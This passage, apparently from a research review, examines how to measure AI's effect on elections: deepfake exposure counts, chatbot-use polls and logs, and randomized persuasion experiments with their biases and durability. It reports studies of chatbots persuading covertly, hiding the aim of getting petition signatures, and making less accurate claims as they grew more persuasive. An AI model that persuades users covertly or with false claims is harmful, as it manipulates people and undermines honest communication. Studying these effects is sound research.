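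The number of fakes that fact-checkers found can't be compared directly with the poll's figure of 16.5 million viewers, because one item can reach a great many people. A single false post that Full Fact checked in May 2026, claiming that a new councillor did not exist, had more than 380,000 views. Fact-checkers also choose what to examine, and they have little reason to check an obvious joke. To compare the figures, a researcher would need to know how many people saw each AI-generated item, including items that no fact-checker wrote about.

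The choice of items also affects trends. Full Fact (2026) suspected that AI had played a part in four of the fact checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025. The charity warns that its staff choose these cases, which may not reflect how common AI-generated content is. It published more than 750 fact checks and related pieces in 2025, or about 63 a month, so 27 would be around two-fifths of an average month's output. The share that Bengio and colleagues cite for flagged social media content is only about 1%. Both figures may be correct for the material they cover, but each is based on content that somebody had already picked out as suspect, so neither estimates what an ordinary user sees.

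A more useful count would begin with a random sample of political posts and weight each one by its views. Software would probably have to classify the posts, and the misclassification formula applies to software too. If 1% of posts are AI-generated, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the others, it will flag 0.9% + 4.95% = 5.85% of all posts, about six times the true share. If both rates are known, the true share can be recovered by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the flagged share and dividing by the difference between the detection and false-alarm rates: (5.85 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5) = 1%. This correction won't work with human judges like those in the Utah Valley experiment, because their two rates are so close that the division magnifies every small error.

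The Electoral Commission, which oversees UK elections, piloted a deepfake detection tool during the May campaign, partly to gauge how widespread deepfakes were. Cooke reported in June that findings were at least six months away. Full Fact welcomed the pilot but asked public bodies to be open about how well such tools work. Without the tool's error rates, a count of the deepfakes it detected would be hard to interpret.

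### Polls of concern

Articles about exposure often quote figures on how worried people are. In the Demos poll, 42% of respondents were worried about deepfakes affecting the May elections and 23% were not. In a March 2026 Marist University poll cited by FiftyPlusOne, 85% of Americans thought AI-generated political content would spread misinformation about the midterms. A YouGov poll for Full Fact the same month found that 80% of UK adults were concerned about political misinformation of any kind. The Scottish Election Study's *Fake news, real concern* (2026) reports that in February, about three months before they voted, Scottish voters were widely aware of deepfakes and significantly concerned about them.

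None of this measures exposure, because people can worry about deepfakes they have only read about, and someone fooled by a deepfake has no reason to worry about it. A news story about 16.5 million viewers could also raise concern even if nobody saw another fake.

Concern about misinformation doesn't measure persuasion either. In Full Fact's poll, 27% of the people who were concerned, or about 22% of all adults, said misinformation had affected how likely they were to vote. These answers are self-reports, so they have the faults that Graham and Coppock found in questions about attitude change. They also cover misinformation from every source, and most of it may have nothing to do with AI.

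But suspicion of AI-generated content can also cause problems. During the Scottish campaign, social media users questioned whether a picture shared by the SNP leader, John Swinney, was AI-generated. It was a photograph of a real event, and his party said it had quickly edited the image to lighten a billboard in the background.

### Asking people about chatbots

Polls disagree widely on how many people use chatbots for politics, even though chatbots should be easier to ask about than deepfakes because people usually know when they have opened one. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by the Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton University, cites estimates for US adults ranging from 8% in a Pew Research Center survey to 40% in one by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. According to Pew's *How Americans Followed the 2026 Midterm Results* (2026), most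 of the 8% had looked for information about candidates or issues.

Results from other surveys fall between these figures or just outside them. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, a newsletter article, reports a poll conducted with the Rainey Center. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) describes a Change Research survey of 1,892 registered voters, and Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) covers 1,000 US adults.

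| Survey | People surveyed | What the figure covers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | US adults | Using chatbots for information about the midterms | 8% |
| Anchor Change | US voters | Having ever used AI tools to learn about politics or decide as a voter | 9% |
| Caucus AI | US registered voters | Being likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% |
| Demos | UK adults | Having used an AI service for information about the May elections | 20% |
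| NCoC and Carter Center | US adults | Having used AI for election-related information | 40% |
| Verasight | US adults | Using chatbots at least sometimes to inform themselves about politics | about 44% |

Growth in chatbot use can't explain this spread, because Verasight published the highest figure in April and Anchor Change's 9% comes from May. Wording probably explains much of it. Someone who asked a chatbot how tariffs work has informed themselves about politics, but may not think of this as help with a decision "as a voter". The Demos question covered AI services in general, which Lepper lists as including Google's AI Overviews, so it counted people who had only used a search engine. Caucus AI asked about the future, and people don't always do what they expect to.

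All these questions also count someone who made one query the same as someone who made a hundred, so they don't measure how much political content people received. They estimate how many people have had any political contact with a chatbot, which is a useful upper limit on how many people it could have persuaded.

### Reading chatbot logs

Company logs record what people typed, so they don't depend on anyone's memory. Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week for *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (14 October 2026). About 5.75% of US conversations on its consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues. About 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting, and in about 0.01% the user asked whom or what to vote for.

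These shares depend on how the company defines its categories. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026), a newsletter article based on data that Anthropic released for April and May, puts politics at about half a per cent of US conversations, about the same share as home furnishing. The difference from 5.75% comes largely from how the conversations were categorized. The April and May data sort each conversation by its main topic, and one of the topics is "politics and public record". The October analysis also included people following the news, doing academic research on policy or finding their way around government services.

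These estimates also depend on the date. In eight states that held primaries in May, the political share of conversations rose by about 0.1 percentage points compared with 22 states that voted later, an increase of roughly 20%. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, around ten times the share in the October analysis. A sample from one ordinary week would miss the period when chatbots have the most opportunity to affect a vote.

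The logs are too large for people to read, so Claude classifies the conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the tool, Anthropic Insights, in which Claude reads each sampled conversation and answers a fixed set of questions about it. Anthropic warns that if a question requires a judgement about every conversation, Claude will give one even when it has little evidence.

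Even a tiny error rate matters for rare categories. If all 250,000 conversations were American, 0.01% would be only 25 of them. If Claude wrongly applied the label to one conversation in 10,000, false positives alone would account for the whole figure. The Free Systems analysis is somewhat reassuring because it produced a similar figure by a different method. It found that 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. Political conversations were 0.5% of the total, so that is 0.015% of all conversations. But this figure also relies on Claude's reading of the conversations.

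The share of conversations about an election can also differ from the share of people who have them. If 1,000 users each hold 50 conversations in a month and 0.5% of the total concern the election, those 250 conversations could come from 250 people, a quarter of the users, or from 25 people who had ten each, only 2.5% of the users. So Anthropic's 0.51% doesn't conflict with polls in which 8% or even 40% of adults say they have used AI for election information. To convert one kind of figure into the other, Anthropic would have to count the accounts that discussed the election over a whole campaign. Even then, the result would cover only Claude's users, who may differ from the much larger number of people who use ChatGPT.

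Requests for help deciding how to vote are rare but may still matter. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for this help in lower-profile contests, such as judicial elections and ballot measures. Voters often know little about these contests, and a chatbot's answer may be most of what they read before choosing.

### AI summaries in search results

Many people see AI-generated political information without opening a chatbot, because search engines now put AI-written summaries above their links. In the Caucus AI survey, 62% of voters said they would use Google Search to learn about candidates, about four times as many as expected to use a chatbot. Someone who reads one of these summaries will probably remember googling the candidate, and may well say no if a pollster asks whether they have used AI for political information.

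Figures are much higher when surveys ask about the summaries themselves. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites a Pew survey in which 65% of Americans said they came across AI summaries at least sometimes. Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* examined a month of respondents' browsing and found that most had visited a search page with an AI summary. This method counts exposure even when people don't notice the summary or don't realise that AI wrote it.

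States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) cites another Pew figure, that 60% of US adults read the AI summaries above their search results. If 62% of voters search for candidates and 60% of them read the summaries, about 37% of voters would be getting AI-written information about candidates. This estimate assumes that Google shows summaries as often for election searches as for other searches.

States United, an American organisation that works on elections, found that Google sometimes doesn't show written summaries for common voter questions. Its researchers were testing these questions in early 2026. Around 2 February, many of the answers shrank from an average of about 225 words to a list of links. The summaries returned on some days and then disappeared again. Spot checks suggested that searches on other subjects still produced summaries throughout this period. An estimate of exposure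 to political summaries therefore needs records of real election searches, including what appeared on the page each time.

### How much of this is persuasion?

Most political conversations in the Free Systems analysis produced explanations, analyses or summaries, which are not necessarily attempts to persuade. An explanation can still favour one side, and the Algorithms+Elections Project tried to measure how often that happens in people's own accounts.

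In the last days before the midterms, the project recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension submitted the same political questions through each person's account four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies then rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with no indication of which answers had drawn on memory.

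Only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote contained an open endorsement. With memory on, however, answers leaned an average of 0.10 standard deviations further towards the user's own party. That figure measures the slant of the answers rather than anyone's attitudes, so it can't be compared with the effects in persuasion experiments. The results are also preliminary. Because the researchers wrote the questions, the results show what answers users would get but not how often users ask such questions.

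A chatbot's owner could also try to expose users to persuasion by having the chatbot raise a subject unprompted. Velez and colleagues ran the platform they studied, so they could measure this directly. After eight weeks, 60% of participants with the covertly persuasive assistant had encountered its chosen topic at least once.

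## What do randomized experiments find, and how far can their numbers be trusted?

Most researchers use survey experiments to test whether AI-generated content persuades people. These experiments consistently find that a few minutes with a language model changes the answers people give. It is harder to establish how closely those changes match changes in opinion.

### One experiment from start to finish

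Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments in the UK, published in *Science* in December 2025 as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. Participants first rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed with a series of statements about one of 707 political issues. They were then randomly assigned to a group. Those in the main group talked with one of 19 language models, instructed to argue for a fixed position using one of eight randomly chosen strategies. A control group had no persuasive conversation. In two of the experiments, another group instead read a 200-word message written by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5.

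The conversation runs for two to ten turns, and participants can stop after the second and still be paid. Everyone then rates the same statements again, and the effect is the difference between the conversation group's later ratings and the control group's. A month after the first experiment, the researchers surveyed participants again to measure how much of the effect remained.

The paper reported 76,977 participants, but a February 2026 correction clarified that this was the number of responses and that fewer people took part. Repeat participation doesn't by itself bias the estimated effect, but two responses from one person provide less information than one response each from two people.

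In the third experiment, a conversation with the newest release of GPT-4o moved ratings by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5, 9.1 for Grok-3 and 8.6 for an older release of GPT-4o. For GPT-4o, conversation moved ratings 2.94 points more than a 200-word written message did, an advantage of 41%. This implies that the message alone moved ratings by about 7 points (2.94 ÷ 0.41), roughly 70% of the effect of a conversation, even though the conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

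### What made the chatbots more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues found that larger models were more persuasive, as many people had feared. The effect grew by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model. But two releases of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison, which is more than the fitted curve predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power. The releases differed in *post-training*, the stage at which a developer adjusts the behaviour of a model that has already learned from a large body of text.

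For their own post-training, the researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a participant's view. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average. Tailoring the arguments to the participant added 0.4 points.

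The most successful of the eight strategies was supplying facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use this strategy, and fewer than 10 with the other strategies. The researchers checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

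People may be poor at detecting false claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants felt their partner had "lied or made things up". False claims were also about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones.

The fact-heavy instruction's advantage has not held for every model. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave the same instruction to four models in an August 2025 experiment with 12,988 Americans. The chatbots argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition or against a higher minimum wage. The table shows how many percentage points each model added to the share of people taking its side, compared with people who received no persuasive message.

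| Model | Plain instruction to persuade | Instruction to use facts and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |

Of the four changes, only the fall for GPT-4.1 is too large for chance to explain.

### Voters and candidates

Hause Lin and colleagues applied the method to real elections in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025). Voters in the United States, Canada and Poland talked with a chatbot that argued for one of the leading candidates. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) describes the effects as several times larger than those of typical political advertisements.

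*Nature* also published the referees' reports, which discuss an earlier manuscript that covered only the 2024 US presidential race, with just over 2,000 participants, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics, with about 500. One referee put the shifts at 2 to 3 points on a 0–100 scale, with about a third of the effect left after more than a month. These shifts are far smaller than those on policy issues in the British experiments, perhaps because most American voters already had firm views of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. The chatbot that argued for Trump made more false statements than the one that argued for Harris.

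Another referee asked how many participants had switched sides, since a drop from 100 to 98 might mean little. The comparison with advertising is also indirect because, as Chen and colleagues point out, the advertising figures came from earlier experiments with different participants in different settings.

The referees' most serious objection concerned the chatbot's strategies. In the most persuasive conversations, the chatbot tended to be polite, use factual arguments and tailor its replies, but one referee said this was only a correlation. A chatbot reacts to the person it is talking with, so it may give calm, factual replies to a receptive participant and end up quarreling with a hostile one. The receptive participant would have been persuaded more whichever strategy the chatbot used.

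Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning strategies at random. Instructions to recast the issue in the participant's moral terms, or to draw the participant out with sympathetic questions, produced less persuasion than an instruction simply to persuade. But they did not randomly assign the number of claims, so the same objection applies to their finding that more claims go with more persuasion. That correlation was 0.76, and its interval, from 0.05 to 0.99, is compatible with almost any positive relationship.

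### Chatbots against human persuaders

In June 2026 researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities released *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. It covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was a person or a machine. In the first three of its four experiments, each conversation was about one of ten British policy proposals. The researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, let them vote on which positions to argue, paid them for about eight hours of preparation and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Most of the debaters returned for a second experiment, after practising against the AI and reading what it would have said at points in their earlier conversations.

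The table gives effects in points on a 0–100 scale. The middle column compares each group with a neutral chat about a non-political subject.

| Human persuaders | Their own effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

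None of the 275 individuals in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average. Speed and length seem to explain much of the gap. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to human length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6), and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. This is better evidence that volume matters than a correlation would be, because people were randomly assigned to the slower version. But the limits changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so the result can't separate their effects.

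In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, and canvassers from a fundraising firm raised it by 6.6 pence.

Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with a human advocate's video, a format that political campaigns also use. The chatbots raised support for in-state tuition by an average of 20.3 percentage points, and the video raised it by 13.5. The researchers conclude that newer models have overtaken campaign advertisements, since the chatbot in the earlier tuition experiment had only matched the teacher's video. But the teacher's video lasted three minutes and the new one lasted only 30 to 60 seconds, which may explain some of the models' apparent improvement.

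On the minimum wage, a technical fault left the human video blank, so the researchers used an estimate of 9.7 points from their earlier study. When they reweighted that study's participants to resemble the new ones, the estimate fell to 5.9. The models averaged 13.6 points, more than either estimate. The two groups of participants differed only slightly on the characteristics measured, yet adjusting for those differences removed about 40% of the effect, so an estimate from one group may not be much use for another.

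Tadepalli describes a meta-analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 that found AI about as persuasive as humans on average, with wide variation by model, topic and whether the AI held a conversation. In November 2026 Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and Kobi Hackenburg released the first report of the AI Trials Observatory, a continuously updated review of randomized trials on how generative AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite its finding that, across nine trials, discussing conspiracy theories with an AI reduced belief in them by an average of 0.45 SD.

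Pooling trials reduces random error but not a bias that the trials share. If eager participants add 0.1 SD to every result, the average will be 0.1 SD too high however many trials are pooled.

### Participants who guess the purpose

Someone who realizes that a study is about persuasion may try to be helpful by reporting a larger shift than they feel. Researchers call this a *demand effect*, and it normally inflates results. Participants can tell when a chatbot is trying to persuade them. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, people who had the openly persuasive conversation rated the chatbot 1.55 SD higher on trying to persuade them than people who had chatted about autumn. Random assignment can't remove this bias, because only the persuasion group sees the cue.

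Noticing an attempt at persuasion can also make people resist it. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some participants a short warning about AI. Across all their tests, warnings cut the persuasive effect by 48%, with an interval from 37% to 60%. A sentence or two in the instructions can therefore roughly halve the effect an experiment measures. The warning may have made people examine the arguments more closely, or they may have inferred from it which answer would look sensible. One experiment measured a decision about donating money as well as stated attitudes, which makes the second explanation somewhat less likely.

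Simply naming AI as the author appears to matter much less. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans policy messages written by GPT-4o. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, some were told that a human expert did, and the rest saw no label. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the persuasive effect by 0.1 points (interval −1.7 to 2.0).

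The results for human persuaders allow a rough limit on demand effects, in which participants shift their ratings only to be obliging. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ordinary members of the public moved ratings by 4.7 points, while the AI moved them by roughly 13. Even if the entire 4.7 points were a demand effect, an equal effect for the AI would leave more than 8 points unexplained. But the demand effect may be larger for the AI, because sending 294 words of argument at a time makes the study's aim more obvious than a stranger typing two sentences does.

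### Asking the same question twice

Most of these experiments measure participants' attitudes both before and after the conversation to make the estimate more precise. If the two answers have a correlation of *r*, adjusting for the first multiplies the variance of the estimate by about 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.9, the variance is multiplied by about 0.19, which improves precision as much as having about five times as many participants. In the invented tram experiment with 2,000 people, the interval around the 6-point effect would shrink from 3.8–8.2 to about 5.0–7.0.

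The drawback is that the first question may influence the second answer. People who like to appear consistent will stay close to their first rating, which makes the effect look smaller. Others will take the repeated question as a hint that they should have changed their minds, which makes it look larger. The direction of the overall bias is therefore uncertain. A control group that answers twice accounts for changes that would have happened without the argument, but it can't correct for the hint, which only makes sense to people who have just been given an argument.

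Without such a control group, a study counts ordinary drift in people's answers as persuasion. Gallegos and colleagues report that their messages moved people by 9.74 points, but this is the average change from before to after, and everyone in the study read a message. Their finding about labels doesn't have this problem, because all three groups answered twice and drift affected them equally, so it cancels out when the groups are compared.

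### Who leaves, who signs up and who pays attention

Random assignment makes groups alike at the start, but they may not stay alike if people leave. Participants who dislike having their views challenged may abandon a persuasive conversation, while similar people in the control group finish a conversation about a neutral topic. The people who remain in the treatment group are then easier to persuade, and the estimated effect is too large. A referee of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* raised this possibility, noting that people willing to continue the conversation may be more amenable to language models.

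*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* gives the most detailed account of such losses. Between 3.5% and 5% of participants who had found a partner left before giving their final answer. In two of the four experiments, people talking with humans were more likely to leave. The researchers therefore calculated *Lee bounds*, which show how much the missing people could matter in the best and worst cases.

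Suppose 100 people talk with an AI and 96 finish, and their ratings average 62 out of 100. Another 100 talk with a human and 92 finish, with an average of 56. The AI group has four extra finishers who would have quit if they had talked with a human, but nobody knows which four. If they gave the highest ratings, say 100 each, removing them lowers the AI group's average to 60.3 and its lead from 6 points to 4.3. If they gave the lowest, say 0 each, removing them raises the lead to 8.7. The true lead is between these bounds, provided that nobody who finished with the human would have quit with the AI. In the actual study both bounds were above zero, so uneven dropout can't explain the AI's lead.

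A calculation like this can't account for people who never signed up. Most of the experiments recruit through Prolific, a website where people take studies for pay. These people may be more willing than most voters to consider an unfamiliar argument, so the estimates are probably too high. Velez and colleagues provide an unusually direct comparison, because they tested overt conversations about universal basic income on two kinds of participant. Registered voters recruited by email moved by 0.36 SD. In a separate experiment on Prolific, people moved by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2 and by 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5, the two models used on the main study's platform.

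Other differences may contribute to that gap. The registered voters had used an AI assistant for about twelve weeks and had repeatedly answered the same question about basic income. The spread of opinion may also differ between the samples, and a narrower spread makes any given shift larger in SD units. Even so, the estimates of 0.36 and 0.82 suggest that the effect depends on who takes part, not just on the model.

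Payment also makes participants more attentive. The results can still show how an attentive reader responds, but they overstate the effect on someone who can scroll past. Participants in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues could have left after two turns and still been paid, but they stayed for seven on average, so some clearly found the conversations interesting. However, they had already set time aside for a paid study. Studies of ordinary use are needed to find out whether people would start such a conversation unpaid.

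### Compared with what?

The choice of control group changes what an experiment measures more than it biases the result. If the control group does nothing, the measured effect includes everything about the session, even the mild pleasure or boredom of chatting with a machine. If the control group has a neutral chat with the AI, the comparison removes those influences and leaves the effect of the arguments. If the control group meets a human persuader, the experiment estimates the effect of replacing that person with an AI.

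These questions can have very different answers for the same conversation. In the contest with the elite debaters, the AI moved opinion about 13 points more than a neutral chat did, but only 4.6 points more than a debater did. The smaller figure is a rough guide for a campaign that replaces skilled human advocates with AI, and the larger one for a campaign that reaches people nobody would otherwise have contacted. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* argues that whether AI persuasion leaves people better or worse informed also depends on the persuasion it displaces, much of which is already selective or misleading.

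A control group can also receive a milder version of the treatment. During the warm-up weeks of their field experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which took a favourable view with half of them and weighed the pros and cons with the rest. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD compared with the balanced one. The figure might have been larger or smaller if the control group had chatted about something else, depending on how the balanced version itself affected people.

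### What is left later

Nearly all the headline figures come from answers given within minutes of the conversation, so they overstate any lasting change. Follow-up surveys measure how much of the initial effect remains.

| Study | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o | 1 month | 36–42% |
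| *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, US manuscript | Over a month | About a third |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

The last row comes from September 2026, when the researchers contacted all their participants again and 2,782 people from the three attitude experiments replied. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift about four and a half months later.

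The researchers argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain by participants giving the answers they thought were expected. This argument is persuasive for the 1.9 points that remained, but it is weak evidence about the 11 points that disappeared. Those could have been real changes of mind that wore off, or polite answers from participants who had never changed their minds.

If an effect shrank to 40% of its size every month, only 0.01% would remain after ten months, but the follow-up found 14%. If the different studies are comparable, the effect must fall steeply at first and then level off. Forgetting often follows such a curve, but so would a small lasting change combined with a larger reaction that fades within days, some of it perhaps politeness. An extra survey a day or two after the conversation would help to separate these possibilities, though participants who remember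 the study may still feel inclined to give the answers they think the researchers want.

### Rankings are safer than sizes

Experiments are more reliable for comparing the persuasiveness of two systems than for measuring how much a conversation changes opinion. When an experiment compares two systems, both groups face a persuader, answer the same questions and receive the same pay. An estimate that a conversation moves opinion by 13 points comes from comparing people who faced a persuader with people who didn't, so it includes any bias that comes with facing one.

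If politeness added 4 points to the rating of anyone who had just heard an argument, the AI's true effect in the re-surveyed conversations would be 8.9 points rather than 12.9, and the humans' would be 3.3 rather than 7.3. Both measured effects would be much too large, but the AI's lead would still be 5.6 points.

The ratio between them is less stable, rising from 1.8 to 2.7 once the 4 points are subtracted. Percentage comparisons have the same weakness, because they divide by an effect whose size is uncertain. Hackenburg and colleagues report that prompting raised persuasiveness by as much as 27%, from 8.34 points to 10.60. If 4 points of each figure came from politeness, the increase would be 52%. If instead everyone exaggerated their true shift by half, the 27% would be right but the gap in points would be too large. Only the ranking of the two instructions is unaffected by both kinds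 of error.

Ratios are also unreliable when the smaller effect is estimated imprecisely. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* describes the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers at raising money, based on gains of 21.3 and 6.6 pence. The interval for the canvassers runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so even if the AI's figure were exact, the ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 14.

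A ranking can still be wrong if the bias differs between the groups. This risk is greater when an experiment compares an AI with a human, because their messages differ in length and pace, than when it compares two chatbots on the same interface. The AI's lead over humans has, however, held up in several checks. It was statistically clear in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined, and a lead of 1.5 points remained at the follow-up, when the incentive to please should have been much weaker.

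Rankings of AI models hold only for the versions and instructions tested. Chen and colleagues found that, overall, Claude was the most persuasive and Grok the least, and a second experiment with 6,157 people and newer models gave the same result. But GPT-4.1 came second of four with the plain instruction and last with the fact-heavy one. In the third experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the two releases of GPT-4o finished first and last, with GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 between them.

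## Do changed survey answers predict changed behaviour?

Campaigns and charities want people to vote, give money or come to meetings, but most experiments on AI persuasion only measure ratings on a scale. Those ratings could still stand in for action if the conversations that change people's answers most also change their behaviour most. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested this in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, released in April 2026 and later published in *PNAS*, and found no evidence of such a relationship.

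### Real petitions and real money

Their two experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults on Prolific. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of eight issues, such as facial recognition or the treatment of mother pigs, each with a real petition run by a campaigning organisation. Participants rated their support for the petition and the organisation on seven-point scales, talked with a chatbot for two to ten turns, and then rated both again. Most talked with a model instructed to get them to sign the petition without revealing that aim. The control group discussed a neutral topic such as recycling or artificial sweeteners.

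Next, a pop-up window offered everyone the petition, and the researchers counted only completed signatures. They didn't store the names and email addresses, which went to the petition website, so they presumably couldn't check whether any were false.

Persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The second used newer models, two new issues and a different set of strategies, so the rise can't be credited to any one of these. The chatbots also changed attitudes and had sizeable effects on giving. The acts varied in what they cost the participant:

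| Act | Experiment | What it cost the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | Both | A little time, a name and an email address |
| Donating part of a bonus of £0.50 to £4 | First | Their own money |
| Clicking repeatedly to raise £0.03 a click, up to £3 | First | Up to 100 dull clicks |
| Directing £0.25 to the organisation, to the charity evaluator GiveWell or to neither | Second | Nothing |

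In the simplest sense, changed survey answers do predict changed behaviour. On average, conversations that changed attitudes also changed behaviour, and the same was true when *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared AI with professional fundraisers. But attitudes are a less reliable guide to *which* conversations lead to the most action.

### A missing correlation

The first experiment tested five models with three kinds of instruction each, giving 15 persuasive conditions. Across these conditions, the correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing was 0.05, much lower than it would be if attitudes were a good proxy for signing. In the second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies, the correlation was 0.18.

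These are correlations between *effects*. Knowing how far a chatbot moved people's ratings was of little help in predicting how many extra signatures it produced. Attitudes are still related to behaviour, since someone who supports a petition is more likely to sign it than someone who opposes it.

Fifteen points and eight points are very few for estimating a correlation. If we treat the conditions as a random sample of possible conditions, the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.47 to 0.55 for the first experiment and from −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. The combined estimate is about 0.09, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.51. The data therefore rule out a very strong correlation across conditions like these, but not a moderate one.

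The eight strategies differed only slightly in how many signatures they produced, which left little variation for attitudes to predict and made a link harder to see. A comparison between a very effective persuader and a very ineffective one might well show attitudes and signatures rising together.

Measurement error could also hide a link. In the second experiment, about 1,000 people received each strategy. If half of them signed, chance alone would give each strategy's signing rate a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. If the strategies' true effects also had a standard deviation of 1.6 points, half of the observed variance would be noise, and a perfect correlation between the true effects would appear as about 0.7 (the square root of a half). If the true standard deviation were 0.8 points, it would appear as about 0.45. Both figures are inside the interval for the second experiment.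 The first experiment had only about 430 people in each condition, so its signing rates were noisier.

The researchers also asked participants how much they had learned. Conditions in which people reported learning more had larger effects on attitudes, with a correlation of 0.87, but self-reported learning did not correlate with the effects on signing. The high correlation suggests that the attitude effects were not mostly noise, although the same people supplied both measures, so both would rise if one condition happened to include more enthusiastic participants. If the signing effects are too noisy to correlate with attitudes, they will also be too noisy to correlate with learning, so the lack of a correlation between learning and signing adds little information.

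A better test compares the strategies that supply information with the rest. In the second experiment, roughly 2,000 people talked with a chatbot that gave them facts about either the issue or what a signature achieves. Another 6,000 talked with one that used a different approach, such as appealing to emotion or helping them plan when to act. Groups of that size would probably reveal a difference of 4 percentage points in signing. The chatbots that supplied information changed attitudes more than the others did, as in earlier experiments, but the researchers found no such advantage for signing.

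### Changing minds and mobilizing supporters

Attitudes also changed mainly among participants who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who did. This suggests that persuasion and *mobilization* (getting people to act on a view they already hold) are partly separate. It is stronger evidence than the correlations because it draws on thousands of individuals instead of a handful of conditions.

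Some of the pattern is due to the scale. The researchers counted people as supporters if their first answer was 6 or 7 out of 7, so supporters could rise by at most one point. A supporter who became more convinced might tick 7 both times. A finer scale might have detected more attitude change among supporters, but it would almost certainly not have made opponents the main source of signatures.

The tram line example shows how this can make a message's effect on attitudes differ from its effect on action. Of 200 residents, 100 support the line and 100 don't. One message explains the economics. It moves each unconvinced resident up one point on a seven-point scale, an average of 0.5 points across all 200. Only two of them sign the petition, which raises signing by 1 percentage point. Another message tells supporters that the council will decide tomorrow. It changes nobody's rating but wins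 30 signatures, raising signing by 15 percentage points. A campaign seeking signatures would choose the less effective message if it tested only attitudes.

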